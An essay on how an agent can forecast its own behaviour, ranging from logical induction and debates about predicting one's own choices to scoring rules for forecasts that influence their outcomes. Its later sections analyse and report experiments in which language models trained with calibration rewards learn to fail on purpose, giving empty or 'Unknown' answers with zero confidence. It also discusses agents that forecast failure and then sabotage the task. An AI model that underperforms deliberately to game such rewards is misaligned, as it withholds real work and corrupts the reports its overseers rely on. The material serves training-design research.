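A program can be uncertain about its own behavior even when it has its complete source code, because it may not have had time to work out what the code does. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this uncertainty, because it assigns probability 1 to every logical consequence of what is known, however long the derivation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about programs and about its own probabilities, and improves them as it computes more.

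"Logical Induction" treats each probability as a price. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70 percent. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proven sentences. Each day the reasoner posts prices, and programs called traders buy and sell at them. A trader may use any strategy whose computing time grows no faster than some power of the number of days so far.

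A trader's holdings have a value under each assignment of true and false to the sentences that is consistent with the proofs found so far. A trader exploits the market if its losses stay within some fixed limit under all these assignments while its possible gains have no limit. Suppose "1 + 1 = 2" costs 50 cents every day and a trader buys one share daily. Once the proof appears, the trader makes 50 cents a day forever, having risked only what it spent before then. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no such trader can exploit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) offers this standard as a partial solution to the problem of reasoning without knowing all the consequences of what one knows.

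Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet the logical induction criterion. The program combines more and more traders into one large trader, giving each a limited budget and a small weight, so that if any of them could exploit the market, the large trader could too. It then sets prices using a map that raises a sentence's price by x if the large trader would buy x shares at the current price, lowers it by x if the trader would sell x shares, and keeps it between $0 and $1. K29 uses the same kind of map, and in both cases Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point. At that point the large trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't profit. The program searches for prices close enough to the fixed point to limit the trader's gain on day n to 2⁻ⁿ dollars, which keeps its total gain below $1.

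Brouwer's theorem requires continuity, so the traders' orders must change continuously with current prices. A trader that buys at 49.99 cents and sells at 50 must place smaller orders at prices in between.

### Beliefs about its own beliefs

The main results concern infinite sequences of sentences that a program can generate quickly, one for each day. They don't guarantee anything about a particular sentence on a particular day.

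The introspection theorem covers claims such as "today's price of sentence n is between 60 and 70 cents". The price of such a claim tends to $1 if the price of sentence n is inside the range by more than a small margin, and to $0 if it is outside by more than that margin. The margin can shrink to zero over time, but the theorem doesn't cover prices right at the edge of the range.

The calibration theorem also weights sentences by their price. Suppose every sentence in the sequence can eventually be proved or refuted, and that for infinitely many n, the price of the nth sentence on day n is between a and b. Sentences priced well inside that range get full weight, and those priced near its edges get less. If the weighted frequency of true sentences converges, its limit is between a and b. Otherwise, the frequency still comes arbitrarily close to that range infinitely often.

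The weaker conclusion is sometimes the best possible. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in each cluster are all true if a particular, very remote digit of π is even, and all false if it is odd. A reasoner that can't compute these digits should give every sentence a probability of 50%. But each new cluster is larger than all the earlier ones combined, so the overall frequency of truth keeps swinging, and these reasonable forecasts look badly calibrated most of the time. If a fast program can determine whether the earlier sentences were true before the reasoner has to forecast the next, a stronger theorem applies, and the average error tends to zero.

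A sentence can refer to its own price, such as "my price today is below 80 cents", with a new copy for each day. Logicians can construct such sentences with a method due to Gödel. If the price is below 80 cents, the sentence is true and a share pays $1; otherwise it is false and the share pays nothing.

Suppose the price were below 79 cents on infinitely many days. A trader could buy on those days, with orders that shrink smoothly to zero as the price rises to 80 cents. Every share it bought would pay $1, so each one bought below 79 cents would earn more than 21 cents. By waiting for earlier purchases to pay out before making new ones, the trader would limit its risk while its profits grew without bound. If instead the price were above 81 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could sell on those days and keep more than 81 cents for each worthless share. Neither can happen in a logical inductor.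 The same argument works for any margin in place of one cent and any threshold p between 0 and 1 in place of 80 cents, so the price tends to p.

The price can't stay at exactly 80 cents, because the sentence would then be false every day and anyone who sold a share daily would make 80 cents each time. If the price is just under 80 cents on a fraction f of days, a steady seller makes about 0.8 − f dollars per share on average and a steady buyer makes f − 0.8. Neither can keep profiting, so f must repeatedly return close to 0.8. An observer who knows the exact price on a given day knows whether the sentence is true, but the traders can't use this because their orders would have to change abruptly at 80 cents.

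A logical inductor is therefore well calibrated about such sentences only in the pooled sense of smooth calibration, like K29 against the visible contrarian.

A logical inductor also trusts its later beliefs, with one exception. Given that it will later consider a sentence more than 95 percent likely, it now assigns that sentence a probability of at least about 95 percent. The exception involves the sentence "my future probability for this sentence is below 50 percent". Given that the future probability will be exactly 50 percent, the inductor assigns the sentence a probability close to zero, because the sentence would then be false. Given only that the future probability will be extremely close to 50 percent, it assigns a probability of about 50 percent.

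### How far the guarantees reach

Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend logical inductors for practical use. Their program runs extremely slowly, and all of these results hold only in the limit. A reasoner could misprice every sentence about itself for the first million days and still meet the standard, because a finite number of errors gives traders only a finite profit. There is also no general way to calculate how long prices take to become accurate. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any price below $1, such as 99 cents, and compute a day after which the sentence would stay above that price if it were provable. A second program could then test whether a sentence is provable by searching both for a proof and for a price that contradicts one of these predictions. One search would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence never tends to $1. But no program can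 decide in general which sentences are provable, so the first program can't exist.

The results show that self-reference alone doesn't prevent a computable agent from forecasting itself well, provided it tolerates small errors near the point where its forecast would change its behavior. They are much less informative about an agent that has to answer within a fixed time. When a language model is asked once whether it will refuse a request, nothing corrects its estimate the way the traders correct a price.

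Logical induction doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem by itself. If an agent provably takes the five, the probability of "I take the ten" tends to zero, and Garrabrant and colleagues give no guarantee that probabilities conditional on such a sentence are reasonable.

Forcing the agent to experiment helps. Suppose it faces the choice every day and takes the bill with the higher expected payoff, unless its probability of taking that bill is 99 percent or higher, in which case it takes the other. Once it favors the ten, the sentence "I take the ten today" is true exactly when that sentence's price is below 99 cents. By the argument above, the price tends to 99 cents, and the probability of taking the five tends to 1 percent instead of zero. The agent can then divide by that probability, and its expected payoff from the five tends to the correct $5. It must keep taking the five about one day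 in a hundred to keep this estimate sound.

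## Predicting a choice versus making it

A logical inductor works out its own next act the way it works out any other fact, such as a digit of π. People usually compare their options and pick one, and they know what they will do because they have decided to do it.

### Three meanings of "I will refuse"

An auditor asks an accountant what she will do if her boss tells her to backdate an invoice. "I will refuse," she says. She may be making a prediction based on having refused nine of the ten such requests she has had, stating a decision, or making the auditor a promise.

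The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), distinguished predictions from expressions of intention by where the mistake lies when words and events disagree. In her example, a man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the man's list has butter on it and he comes home with margarine, he made the mistake in the shop, and rewriting the list won't fix it. If the detective wrote "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's notes. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) describes this as a difference in "direction of fit", in which a belief should match the world and an intention should make the world match it.

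Suppose an accountant tells an auditor that she won't backdate an invoice. If she is making a prediction and then backdates it, her prediction was false. If she had said she was 90 percent sure, one lapse wouldn't show that she was wrong. To show that, the auditor would have to find that her evidence supported a different number, or that over a long run such forecasts came true much more or less often than 90 percent of the time. If she is stating an intention and backdates the invoice out of fear, she has failed to do what she meant to do. If she changes her mind because the earlier date turns out to be correct, nothing has gone wrong. If she is making a promise, a change of mind isn't enough, and the auditor has to release her.

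In *Heart of DARCness* (2019), Liu and Price use the example of a guest at a bed and breakfast to distinguish commitment from expectation. The owner asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. If he says yes to toast today, she can charge him for it even if he doesn't eat it. If he says he expects to order it tomorrow and then doesn't, she can criticize his prediction but can't charge him.

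When a language model says what it will do, the Brier score treats the statement as a prediction. If the model says it will refuse and then complies, a developer can remove the mismatch by changing either what the model says or what it does, and both changes improve the score equally.

The philosopher David Velleman draws the line between prediction and intention differently from Anscombe. In *Practical Reflection* (1989), he holds that an intention is a belief about what one will do that makes itself true. On his account, people want to understand what they are doing, so they tend to do what they expect of themselves. The accountant wants to refuse, comes to believe that she will, and refuses partly because she believes it. If believing that she will refuse would make her refuse, and believing that she will comply would make her comply, she may believe either, because her evidence will support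 whichever belief she adopts. Velleman calls this liberty "epistemic freedom".

### The argument of Levi and Spohn

Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn argued that people shouldn't assign probabilities to the options they are choosing between. Levi's slogan for this was "deliberation crowds out prediction".

We can apply the argument in Levi's (2007) *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* to a diner who values red wine at 10 and white wine at 6, in the same units as bet payouts.

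1. Suppose that, while deciding, the diner has a credence (a degree of belief, expressed as a probability) that he will order the red.
2. His credence equals his fair betting rate, which is the highest price he would pay for a bet divided by what the bet pays if he wins. Someone who would pay at most 90 for a bet that pays 200 has a credence of 45 percent.
3. Offer him a bet that pays 5 if he orders the red. He controls the order, so he can take the bet and make sure he wins it. Even at a price of 5, that leaves him with 10, as much as the red is worth without the bet and more than the white. His fair price is therefore 5, and his betting rate is 1.
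4. So he is certain that he will order the red.
5. If he is certain that he won't order the white, the white isn't an option for him.
6. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so only the best options are ever available. Principles of rational choice, such as "maximize expected value", then never rule anything out.
7. But such principles must sometimes rule something out. The diner therefore has no credence of the kind supposed in step 1.

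Levi's conclusion is more limited than the slogan. He thinks a deliberator could have such credences but couldn't use them to set betting rates or calculate expected values, and that a probability without those uses is useless. He doesn't claim that the credences are incoherent.

Spohn argued in 1977 that people have no betting rates for their own acts. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, reconstructs the argument with numbers that can be applied to the diner. The diner prefers the red wine by 4, so he will switch to the white only for a gain of more than 4. A bet on the white that costs 10 and pays 15 would gain him 5, so he takes it and orders the white. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same ratio of price to payout, but it would gain him only 2, so he declines. His willingness to bet depends on the size of the gain, so no single ratio can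 be his betting rate.

Spohn also argued, more simply, that a decision maker chooses the act he likes most, however probable it is, so its probability plays no role in the decision.

### Which premises fail

Most critics dispute the step from credence to betting. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, because he expects the prize would keep him awake. A bet on one's own choice similarly interferes with the credence it is supposed to measure.

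Rabinowicz objects that the diner's willingness to take the bet and order the red doesn't show that he would take the bet considered on its own. A motorist stuck behind a slow truck may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate if he might fail to change lanes. Levi answers that the diner controls both the bet and the order, so he can't doubt that he will win. If he doesn't control the order, he isn't deliberating about it. This reply defends step 3 but undermines step 2, because a price that reflects the diner's power to make the bet win measures his control over the order and is little guide to what he believed beforehand. Levi accepts that a betting rate set during deliberation wouldn't reveal a degree of belief. It is still disputed whether a probability is worth having if nobody can infer it from bets.

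Rabinowicz describes an arrangement that would reconnect the diner's betting rate with his credence. The diner agrees to trade a bet that he will order the red, at price C and payout S. He has no idea whether he will be the buyer or the seller. If his credence that he will order the red is p, buying is worth pS − C on average and selling is worth C − pS. If he accepts only when neither value is negative, he accepts only when C/S = p. Because he doesn't know which side he will be on, the deal gives him no new motive to order either wine. Rabinowicz admits that real people would nearly always have some idea which side they would get, so the arrangement shows what the credence means but isn't a practical way to measure it.

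Hájek also rejects step 5. He is certain that he won't drink petrol with his dinner, yet he is able to. Someone can also be certain of choosing rationally without yet knowing which option is rational, since people deliberate partly to find that out. He adds that a ban on credences about one's own options would also rule out credences about other things. Suppose he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Under the ban, he couldn't assign a probability to her worrying while he deliberates.

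The decision theorist James Joyce disputes Spohn's claim that these probabilities have no role in *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions* (2002). He accepts that they don't help to justify an act, and calls it a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should", but he thinks they help to cause the act. As the red comes to look better, the diner grows more confident that he will decide on it, and once he is certain, he has decided. Joyce follows Velleman in treating such beliefs as self-fulfilling, so each increase in confidence supplies its own evidence. The diner may therefore ignore other evidence about what he is likely to do while he is deliberating. Joyce later named this the evidential autonomy thesis.

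Rabinowicz finds another role for these probabilities in a well-known story about a man who believes that Death has predicted whether he will be in Damascus or Aleppo and is waiting there. As the man leans toward Aleppo, he becomes more confident that Death is there, so Damascus looks safer and he starts to favor it instead. His wavering is hard to explain unless he has credences about his own choice.

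### A narrower version of the thesis

Liu and Price defend part of what Levi and Spohn claimed. In one of their examples, a detective named Marple was 75 percent sure before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she learned something new, and she is still thinking it over. It would be misleading to report her credence as 75 percent, and she doesn't have a new one yet. If deliberation is also a kind of updating, then a temporary gap in the diner's credences isn't strange either.

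This makes gaps acceptable, but it doesn't explain why deliberation in particular should produce them. Liu and Price explain this using the work of the philosopher Richard Moran. Someone asked "Do you believe it's raining?" normally looks out of the window instead of examining her own mind. Likewise, a guest asked whether he will have toast considers whether toast would be good. If the owner then asks whether he expects to order toast today, he can only go back to the same decision. While he is deciding, the question about his future behavior becomes a question about what to do, and evidence about his habits doesn't answer that.

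Liu and Price accept much of what critics wanted to keep. A guest choosing what to order may remember yesterday's forecast, and may learn what he will do by deciding. His phone may predict his order from his past behavior, but they don't count the phone as part of the agent because it isn't responsible for the choice. They conclude that Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about which mental states to call beliefs.

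The view that people can't predict a choice while making it is more persuasive as an account of what they should attend to while deciding than as a limit on what they can know. A guest who has ordered toast every morning for a year still knows this when he picks up the menu. The difference may not matter much for practical forecasting, because someone else can make the forecast, or the guest can make it the day before. A language model that forecasts its reply in a separate conversation is similarly removed from the decision. If an operator asks for the forecast in the middle of the task, the answer may be a prediction or the beginning of a decision, and the words alone don't show which.

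*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes a related thesis that nobody can always predict what a free agent will do, even with full information about the agent and its situation, and even if the agent doesn't choose at random. A contrarian that sees the forecast before acting is an example of such an agent.

### Beliefs that change their own truth

In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves published a set of cases in which a person's credence affects the chance of the thing believed. In one, Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and confidence helps him. If his credence that he will make it is x, his chance of making it is also x. In another, Alice is up for promotion, but her insecure boss dislikes confident people and she can't hide what she thinks. If her credence that she will be promoted is x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x.

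| Case | Credences that match the resulting chance | Credences with the lowest expected squared error | Credence that helps the person most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's leap | All | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| Alice's promotion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Bob's chance of success equals whatever probability p he assigns to it (g(p) = p), so evidence can't settle what he should believe. Accuracy favors certainty of success and certainty of failure equally, so his only reason to choose success is that he wants to reach the other side.

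Alice has practical reasons for a credence of 0 that she will be promoted, since it would guarantee the promotion, but it would also make her belief as wrong as possible. If she understood how her boss decides, she couldn't keep that belief, because once she noticed it she would realize that she is about to be promoted.

Accuracy can also conflict with evidence. In another of Greaves's cases, Emily sees a child playing in front of her, and ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. Each of the ten has a one-half chance of coming out if she is certain that the first child is there, but they will all come out if she is certain that the child isn't there. If she believes what she sees, she has a credence of 0.5 in each of ten events, and her total expected squared error is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she denies what she sees, her error on the first child is 1, but she can be certain, and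 right, about the other ten, so her total is also 1. The second set of beliefs is more accurate, yet hardly anyone would call it reasonable. Greaves concluded that no theory on which people choose beliefs for their accuracy, as they choose actions for their results, matches intuition in cases like this.

Michael Caie's *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013) used a self-referring sentence to argue that the pursuit of accuracy can even require breaking the laws of probability. Let S be the sentence "my credence in S is below 50 percent", and let s and n be a person's credences in S and in its negation. If s is 0.5 or more, S is false, and the total squared error is

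s² + (1 − n)².

This error is smallest at s = 0.5 and n = 1, where it equals 0.25. If s is below 0.5, S is true and the error is (1 − s)² + n², which is always more than 0.25. The most accurate credences are therefore 50 percent in S and 100 percent in its negation, which add up to 150 percent. Among credences that add up to 100 percent, the most accurate are 50 and 50, which have twice the error.

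The usual argument that accuracy requires coherence holds the facts fixed while comparing beliefs, and Caie's case shows how much the argument depends on this. Caie also criticized a related attempt by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen to justify the laws of probability. As Mahtani (2014) explains in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, van Fraassen started from the idea that it is good for a person's credences to be calibrated.

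S is true when a person's credence in it is low and false when it is high, so no single credence in S is stable for someone who knows her own credences. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, recommends suspending judgment about a similar sentence. That seems better than having credences in S and its negation that add up to 150 percent, but it doesn't help a forecaster who has to give a number.

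These cases suggest that evidence should first rule out any belief that would make itself wrong, such as Alice's credence of 0, and that if several beliefs remain, as for Bob, the person may then choose among them for practical reasons. Joyce and Velleman say people do much the same whenever they make a decision. Accuracy is a poor tiebreaker because it favors certainty of failure as much as certainty of success. Only the person whose act it is may make this choice, because an outside forecaster who picked Bob's number would be deciding for him whether he survives.

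### A resolution broken six times in ten

A man has resolved ten times to go a month without alcohol and has failed six times. Before his eleventh attempt, his sister asks him how likely he is to succeed, and also asks him to promise that he will.

His four successes in ten attempts suggest a 40 percent chance, but with so few attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 12 to 74 percent. Levi would allow this prediction, because the month depends mostly on choices that the man isn't making yet. Liu and Price quote Frank Ramsey, a founder of the theory of subjective probability, who thought that a person can treat "Shall I be able to keep it up?" as a factual question by dissociating himself from his future self. Evidential autonomy doesn't entitle the man to ignore his six failures, because Joyce restricts it to acts that depend only on the present decision. That might include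 whether he takes the drink in front of him, but not whether he takes one three weeks from now.

His record is harder to fit with Velleman's view. If each of his ten resolutions was a belief that he would succeed, only four of those beliefs came true, so he isn't free to believe whatever he likes about the eleventh.

The record also shows how he does when he starts out confident, and he may do worse if he expects to fail. Suppose his chance of success is 10 percent if he is sure he will fail and rises linearly to 40 percent if he is sure he will succeed. If he believes a forecast p, his chance is then g(p) = 0.1 + 0.3p. If he believes a forecast of 40 percent, his chance falls to 22 percent. The only forecast he can believe without making it wrong is about 14 percent (exactly 1/7). A forecast of 40 percent would be accurate if his sister made it and kept it to herself while he set out sure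 he would succeed.

Whether he should promise is a separate question, which depends on his reasons for stopping and on what his sister will do if she relies on him. He can give her his word and also say, without contradiction, that he will probably fail. If he then drinks, he has wronged her, even if his forecast was good. An unqualified promise would mislead her if she didn't know his record, so he owes her his numerical forecast as well. The promise may also improve his chances, since he made his earlier resolutions only to himself, but he can't tell from his record by how much. He could also make promises that are easier to keep, such as to hand over the bottles tonight.

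The abstract of Berislav Marušić's *Interpersonal Reasoning* (2024) quotes Anscombe's remark that not being believed is an insult and may be an injury. The man might feel insulted if his sister responded to his promise by listing his past failures. But she can accept his word, hold him to it, and still arrange a ride home from the next party in case he breaks it.

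## What scoring rules reward when the forecaster controls the outcome

Suppose the man's sister offers to pay him according to how accurate his forecast is. He can earn the full amount by telling her he has no chance and then having a drink.

Proper scoring rules reward a forecaster most, on average, for reporting its true probability, and the Brier score is one of them. If a coding agent has a 30 percent chance of fixing a fault and forecasts success with probability q, its expected loss is the uncertainty of the outcome plus the squared error of the forecast:

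0.21 + (q − 0.3)².

The last term is zero at q = 0.3, so an honest forecast is best as long as the agent's chance of success stays at 30 percent. But the agent can change that chance. If it deliberately leaves the fault alone and forecasts 0, its expected loss falls from 0.21 to 0.

An honest forecaster with success chance p expects a Brier loss of p(1 − p), which is highest at 50 percent and zero at 0 and 100 percent. An agent scored only on its forecasts therefore gains by making its success certain or impossible, and making it impossible is usually easier. Switching to another strictly proper rule, under which only the true probability scores best, doesn't remove this incentive. By a theorem of Gneiting and Raftery, an honest forecaster's expected score under any such rule is a strictly convex function of p, so it is highest at p = 0, p = 1 or both.

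### When the forecast itself moves the outcome

An agent that never sabotages its work can still gain from a false forecast if the forecast influences what happens. Take the response function g(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p for refusing a request, whose fixed point is 1/3. The expected Brier loss of forecasting p is

g(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − g(p))p² = 0.2 + 0.2p².

A forecast of 0 has the lowest loss, 0.20, even though the model then refuses 20 percent of the time. The correct forecast of 1/3 has a loss of 0.222. Moving from 1/3 to 0 adds 0.04 in squared error, but it makes refusals rarer and so more predictable, which cuts the variance from 0.222 to 0.16.

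In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that an incorrect forecast can get a better expected score than a correct one under every strictly proper rule. For any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a response function that dampens changes in the forecast and has no other fixed point, yet still gives some incorrect forecast a better expected score. They also show that if a smooth response function is drawn at random from a broad family, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is a fixed point between 0 and 1 is zero. Near a correct forecast, a small misreport of size δ reduces accuracy by only about δ², but it changes the variance of the outcome in proportion to δ. Under the Brier score, this effect on variance disappears only if the response function is flat at the fixed point or the fixed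 point is 50 percent.

With two outcomes and the Brier score, the best forecast misses the resulting probability by at most the steepest slope of g times the forecast's distance from 50 percent. In the example, this bound is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percentage points, which is exactly the error of forecasting 0. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random linear responses with five possible outcomes. The straight-line distance between the best forecast and the probabilities it led to averaged 0.10 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of cases. These are toy functions, so the figures don't predict the error of any real system.

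For two outcomes, a designer who knows how steep g can be can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as desired, but the stakes will be very uneven. To keep the error within one percentage point when the slope is at most 0.4, the exponential rule from the proof has to penalize a small misreport nearly 800 times as heavily near a probability of two thirds as near one half. Any other rule with such a guarantee has stakes that grow exponentially in the same way. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

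Penalties for misreporting don't fully solve the problem either. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds an audit whose expected cost grows with the distance between the forecast and the true probability r. In one version of the model, the probability then drifts a fraction α of the way from r toward the forecast. If the expected audit cost is k/2 times the squared distance, the best forecast under the Brier score is

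r + α(2r − 1)/(k + 2 − 4α),

cut off at 0 and 1, provided k is more than 4α − 2. The refusal example has r = 1/3 and α = 0.4. Without audits the formula gives 0, as before. With k = 2 it gives 28 percent, and with k = 20 about 32.7 percent. Chan proves that no finite cost brings the best forecast all the way to r under any strictly proper rule, unless r is 0, 0.5 or 1. A flat fee combined with audits would work, but the auditor would need to know how far the forecast was from the truth.

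### Paying for success as well as accuracy

Developers face this problem when they train language models by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a high reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to reason, give an answer, analyze their uncertainty and state a confidence q. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), pays

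c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that answers correctly with probability p and reports q = p expects

p − p(1 − p) = p².

Getting better at the task always raises this reward. For example, with a 30 percent chance of success, an honest attempt earns 0.09 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 earns 0.

A logarithmic penalty, which costs −ln q after a right answer and −ln(1 − q) after a wrong one, is also proper. But with the same payment for correctness, the honest model's expected reward is

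p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

A model might earn 1 for success and 0 for failure, plus the natural log of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If it succeeds 30 percent of the time and forecasts this accurately, its expected reward is −0.31. It would get 0 by failing deliberately and reporting confidence 0, which is the better strategy whenever its success rate is below about 65 percent. Below 27 percent, even improving lowers its expected reward, which falls from −0.15 to −0.30 as the success rate rises from 5 to 20 percent.

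Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards have this flaw. Let a(q) be the reward for a right answer with confidence q, and b(q) the reward for a wrong one. An honest model with probability p of being right states confidence p and expects a reward of p × a(p) + (1 − p) × b(p). If the reward is proper, a slight change in stated confidence from p barely changes the expected reward, so the expected reward rises with p at the rate a(p) − b(p). Greater ability therefore raises the expected reward as long as a right answer earns more than a wrong one at the same confidence. Since a rises with confidence and b falls, checking confidences near 0 is enough. Under RLCR, right and wrong answers both earn 0 at confidence 0, so it just meets the condition. If the developer doubles the Brier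 penalty, a right answer with confidence 0 earns −1 and a wrong one still earns 0, so the reward fails the condition at low confidence.

| Reward | Honest model's expected reward | Deliberate failure pays if p is |
|---|---|---|
| Minus Brier loss only | −p(1 − p) | Anywhere between 0 and 1 |
| Correctness minus Brier loss | p² | Never |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier loss | p(2p − 1) | Below 0.5 |
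| Correctness minus logarithmic loss | p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) | Below about 0.65 |

In RLCR, the model states its confidence after writing the answer, when it can no longer change the answer. The incentive to fail still exists because the reward reinforces the whole output, including the reasoning and the answer.

### What models learned to do

Damani and colleagues tested the prediction about logarithmic penalties on a toy task. The model saw zero to five random draws from five options with hidden probabilities, then either guessed the next draw or answered "−1" with confidence 0. After training on 10,000 examples, the model with the Brier penalty guessed correctly 34.4 percent of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. The model with the logarithmic penalty answered "−1" on nearly every task, so its accuracy was 0 and its calibration was perfect. The prompt had explicitly offered that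 answer, which made it easy to find. On a realistic set of questions, the logarithmic penalty did not cause this collapse, and accuracy was 59.5 percent, compared with 62.1 percent with the Brier penalty.

Those questions came from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 of them, after removing one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds. Training only for correctness produced 63.0 percent accuracy and an ECE of 0.37, while RLCR produced 62.1 percent and 0.03. On six other datasets, RLCR had an ECE of 0.21, against 0.46 for correctness-only training, and slightly higher accuracy (56.2 against 53.9 percent). RLCR thus improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy, although much of the improvement didn't carry over to unfamiliar questions.

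Removing the reward for correctness and rewarding the whole output with the Brier score alone reduced accuracy to 0, even in a model already trained to answer well. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with confidence 0.

Tan and colleagues found subtler failures. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on a similar version of HotpotQA and sorted the questions by difficulty. Its accuracy was:

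| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier loss | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier loss | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the Brier penalty doubled, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as one would expect if it stopped attempting questions it was likely to get wrong. Some of its answers were "Unknown" with confidence 0. That can be a sensible reply when a necessary paragraph is missing, but it is harder to justify on DeepMath-103K, a set of mathematics problems with checkable answers. Both gameable rewards drove accuracy on that set to almost zero, while training on correctness alone gave between 39 and 53 percent.

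The thresholds show when failing on purpose earns more reward, but they don't predict whether a model will learn to do it during training. On another mathematics set, the model solved about 32 percent of the hard problems with the doubled penalty, nearly the same as without it, although failing on purpose would have earned more reward. Developers who want a logarithmic penalty can reduce it to about a fifth of its size and limit stated confidences to between roughly 0.5 and 99.5 percent. A right answer then never earns less reward than a wrong one, and the smaller penalty didn't noticeably hurt accuracy in these experiments.

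RLCR's remedy works only for outcomes the developer wants more of. Task success is one, but refusal isn't, because rewarding every refusal would teach the model to refuse everything. The developer could instead reward the right decision on each request, but that requires a way to judge when refusing is right.

Training has already made some models' behavior easier to predict. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained models to make their behavior and their descriptions of it agree. When the training adjusted the behavior, the accuracy of a predictor that never saw the descriptions rose from 73.0 to 78.5 percent. When it adjusted the descriptions instead, the predictor's accuracy barely changed, at 73.2 percent. The suggested explanation is that trying to satisfy vague rules pushed the models toward generic good behavior, so the greater predictability may have been harmless. Still, the result shows that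 training can bring descriptions and behavior into agreement by changing the behavior.

### Blocking the learning signal

One remedy is to let the model learn from outcomes without learning that its forecasts influence them. Treutlein and Hudson, in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, analyze training that treats each outcome as a given fact and moves the forecast a small step toward it. In the refusal example, a forecast of p moves on average in proportion to

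g(p) − p = 0.2 − 0.6p,

so it settles at the correct value of 1/3. If the training also took account of how the forecast changes the outcome, it would push p down in proportion to 0.4p until it reached 0.

Like repeated correction in small steps, this converges near a fixed point where the slope of g is below 1. The starting point determines which fixed point the model reaches, so the model doesn't choose among them for its own benefit, but nothing ensures that it reaches a good one.

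Whether the remedy works depends on the training method. Policy-gradient methods try different outputs and reinforce those that score well. Because the scores include any effect the forecast had on the outcome, these methods bring back the incentive to influence it. RLCR uses a policy-gradient method, as does much other reinforcement learning for language models. Searching over training settings and keeping the one with the lowest loss can have the same effect, even if each training run blocks the signal.

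Damani and colleagues tried something similar to prevent deliberate failure. They applied a Brier-only reward to the uncertainty analysis and stated confidence, but not to the reasoning or answer. Accuracy stayed at 62.0 percent and the ECE was 0.08. This keeps the reward from directly reinforcing bad answers, but the same weights produce both the answers and the confidences. The method therefore depends on training one leaving the other mostly unchanged. Blandfort and Pawar found that this did not hold when they trained models on the models' own behavioral records.

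### Scoring only forecasts that nobody read

*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) proposes a "counterfactual oracle". With some small probability, an automated system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, checks it against what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward. The oracle can't raise its reward by influencing what readers do, because it is rewarded only when there are no readers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) expresses the same argument as a diagram in which no path leads from the real world, where people read the answer, to the reward.

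Such an oracle learns to forecast what happens when nobody sees the forecast. Suppose the model in the refusal example refuses 20 percent of the time without a forecast. The oracle reports 20 percent, but if an operator shows the model that number, the model refuses 28 percent of the time. The forecast is an honest estimate of the refusal rate without a forecast, but the operator needs the rate after the model has seen one.

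Scoring only sealed forecasts also assumes that the forecaster can influence the outcome only through its readers. A coding agent that forecasts its own success can seal a forecast of 0 and then fail on purpose, so the original incentive remains. Sealing works better if the forecasts come from a separate system that has no part in the task.

### Forecasting each option separately

Some forecasts influence events only by changing a decision. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example in which policy makers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50 percent. Many cases are certain without distancing and impossible with it, so any single forecast of that chance is wrong. A pair of forecasts, one for each decision, can be right whatever the policy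 makers decide.

This assumes that the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision. An operator could ask an agent for its chance of success with and without a human reviewer, to remove the forecast's effect on whether a reviewer takes part. But if the agent reads its forecast before starting work, the forecast can still change how well it performs, with or without a reviewer.

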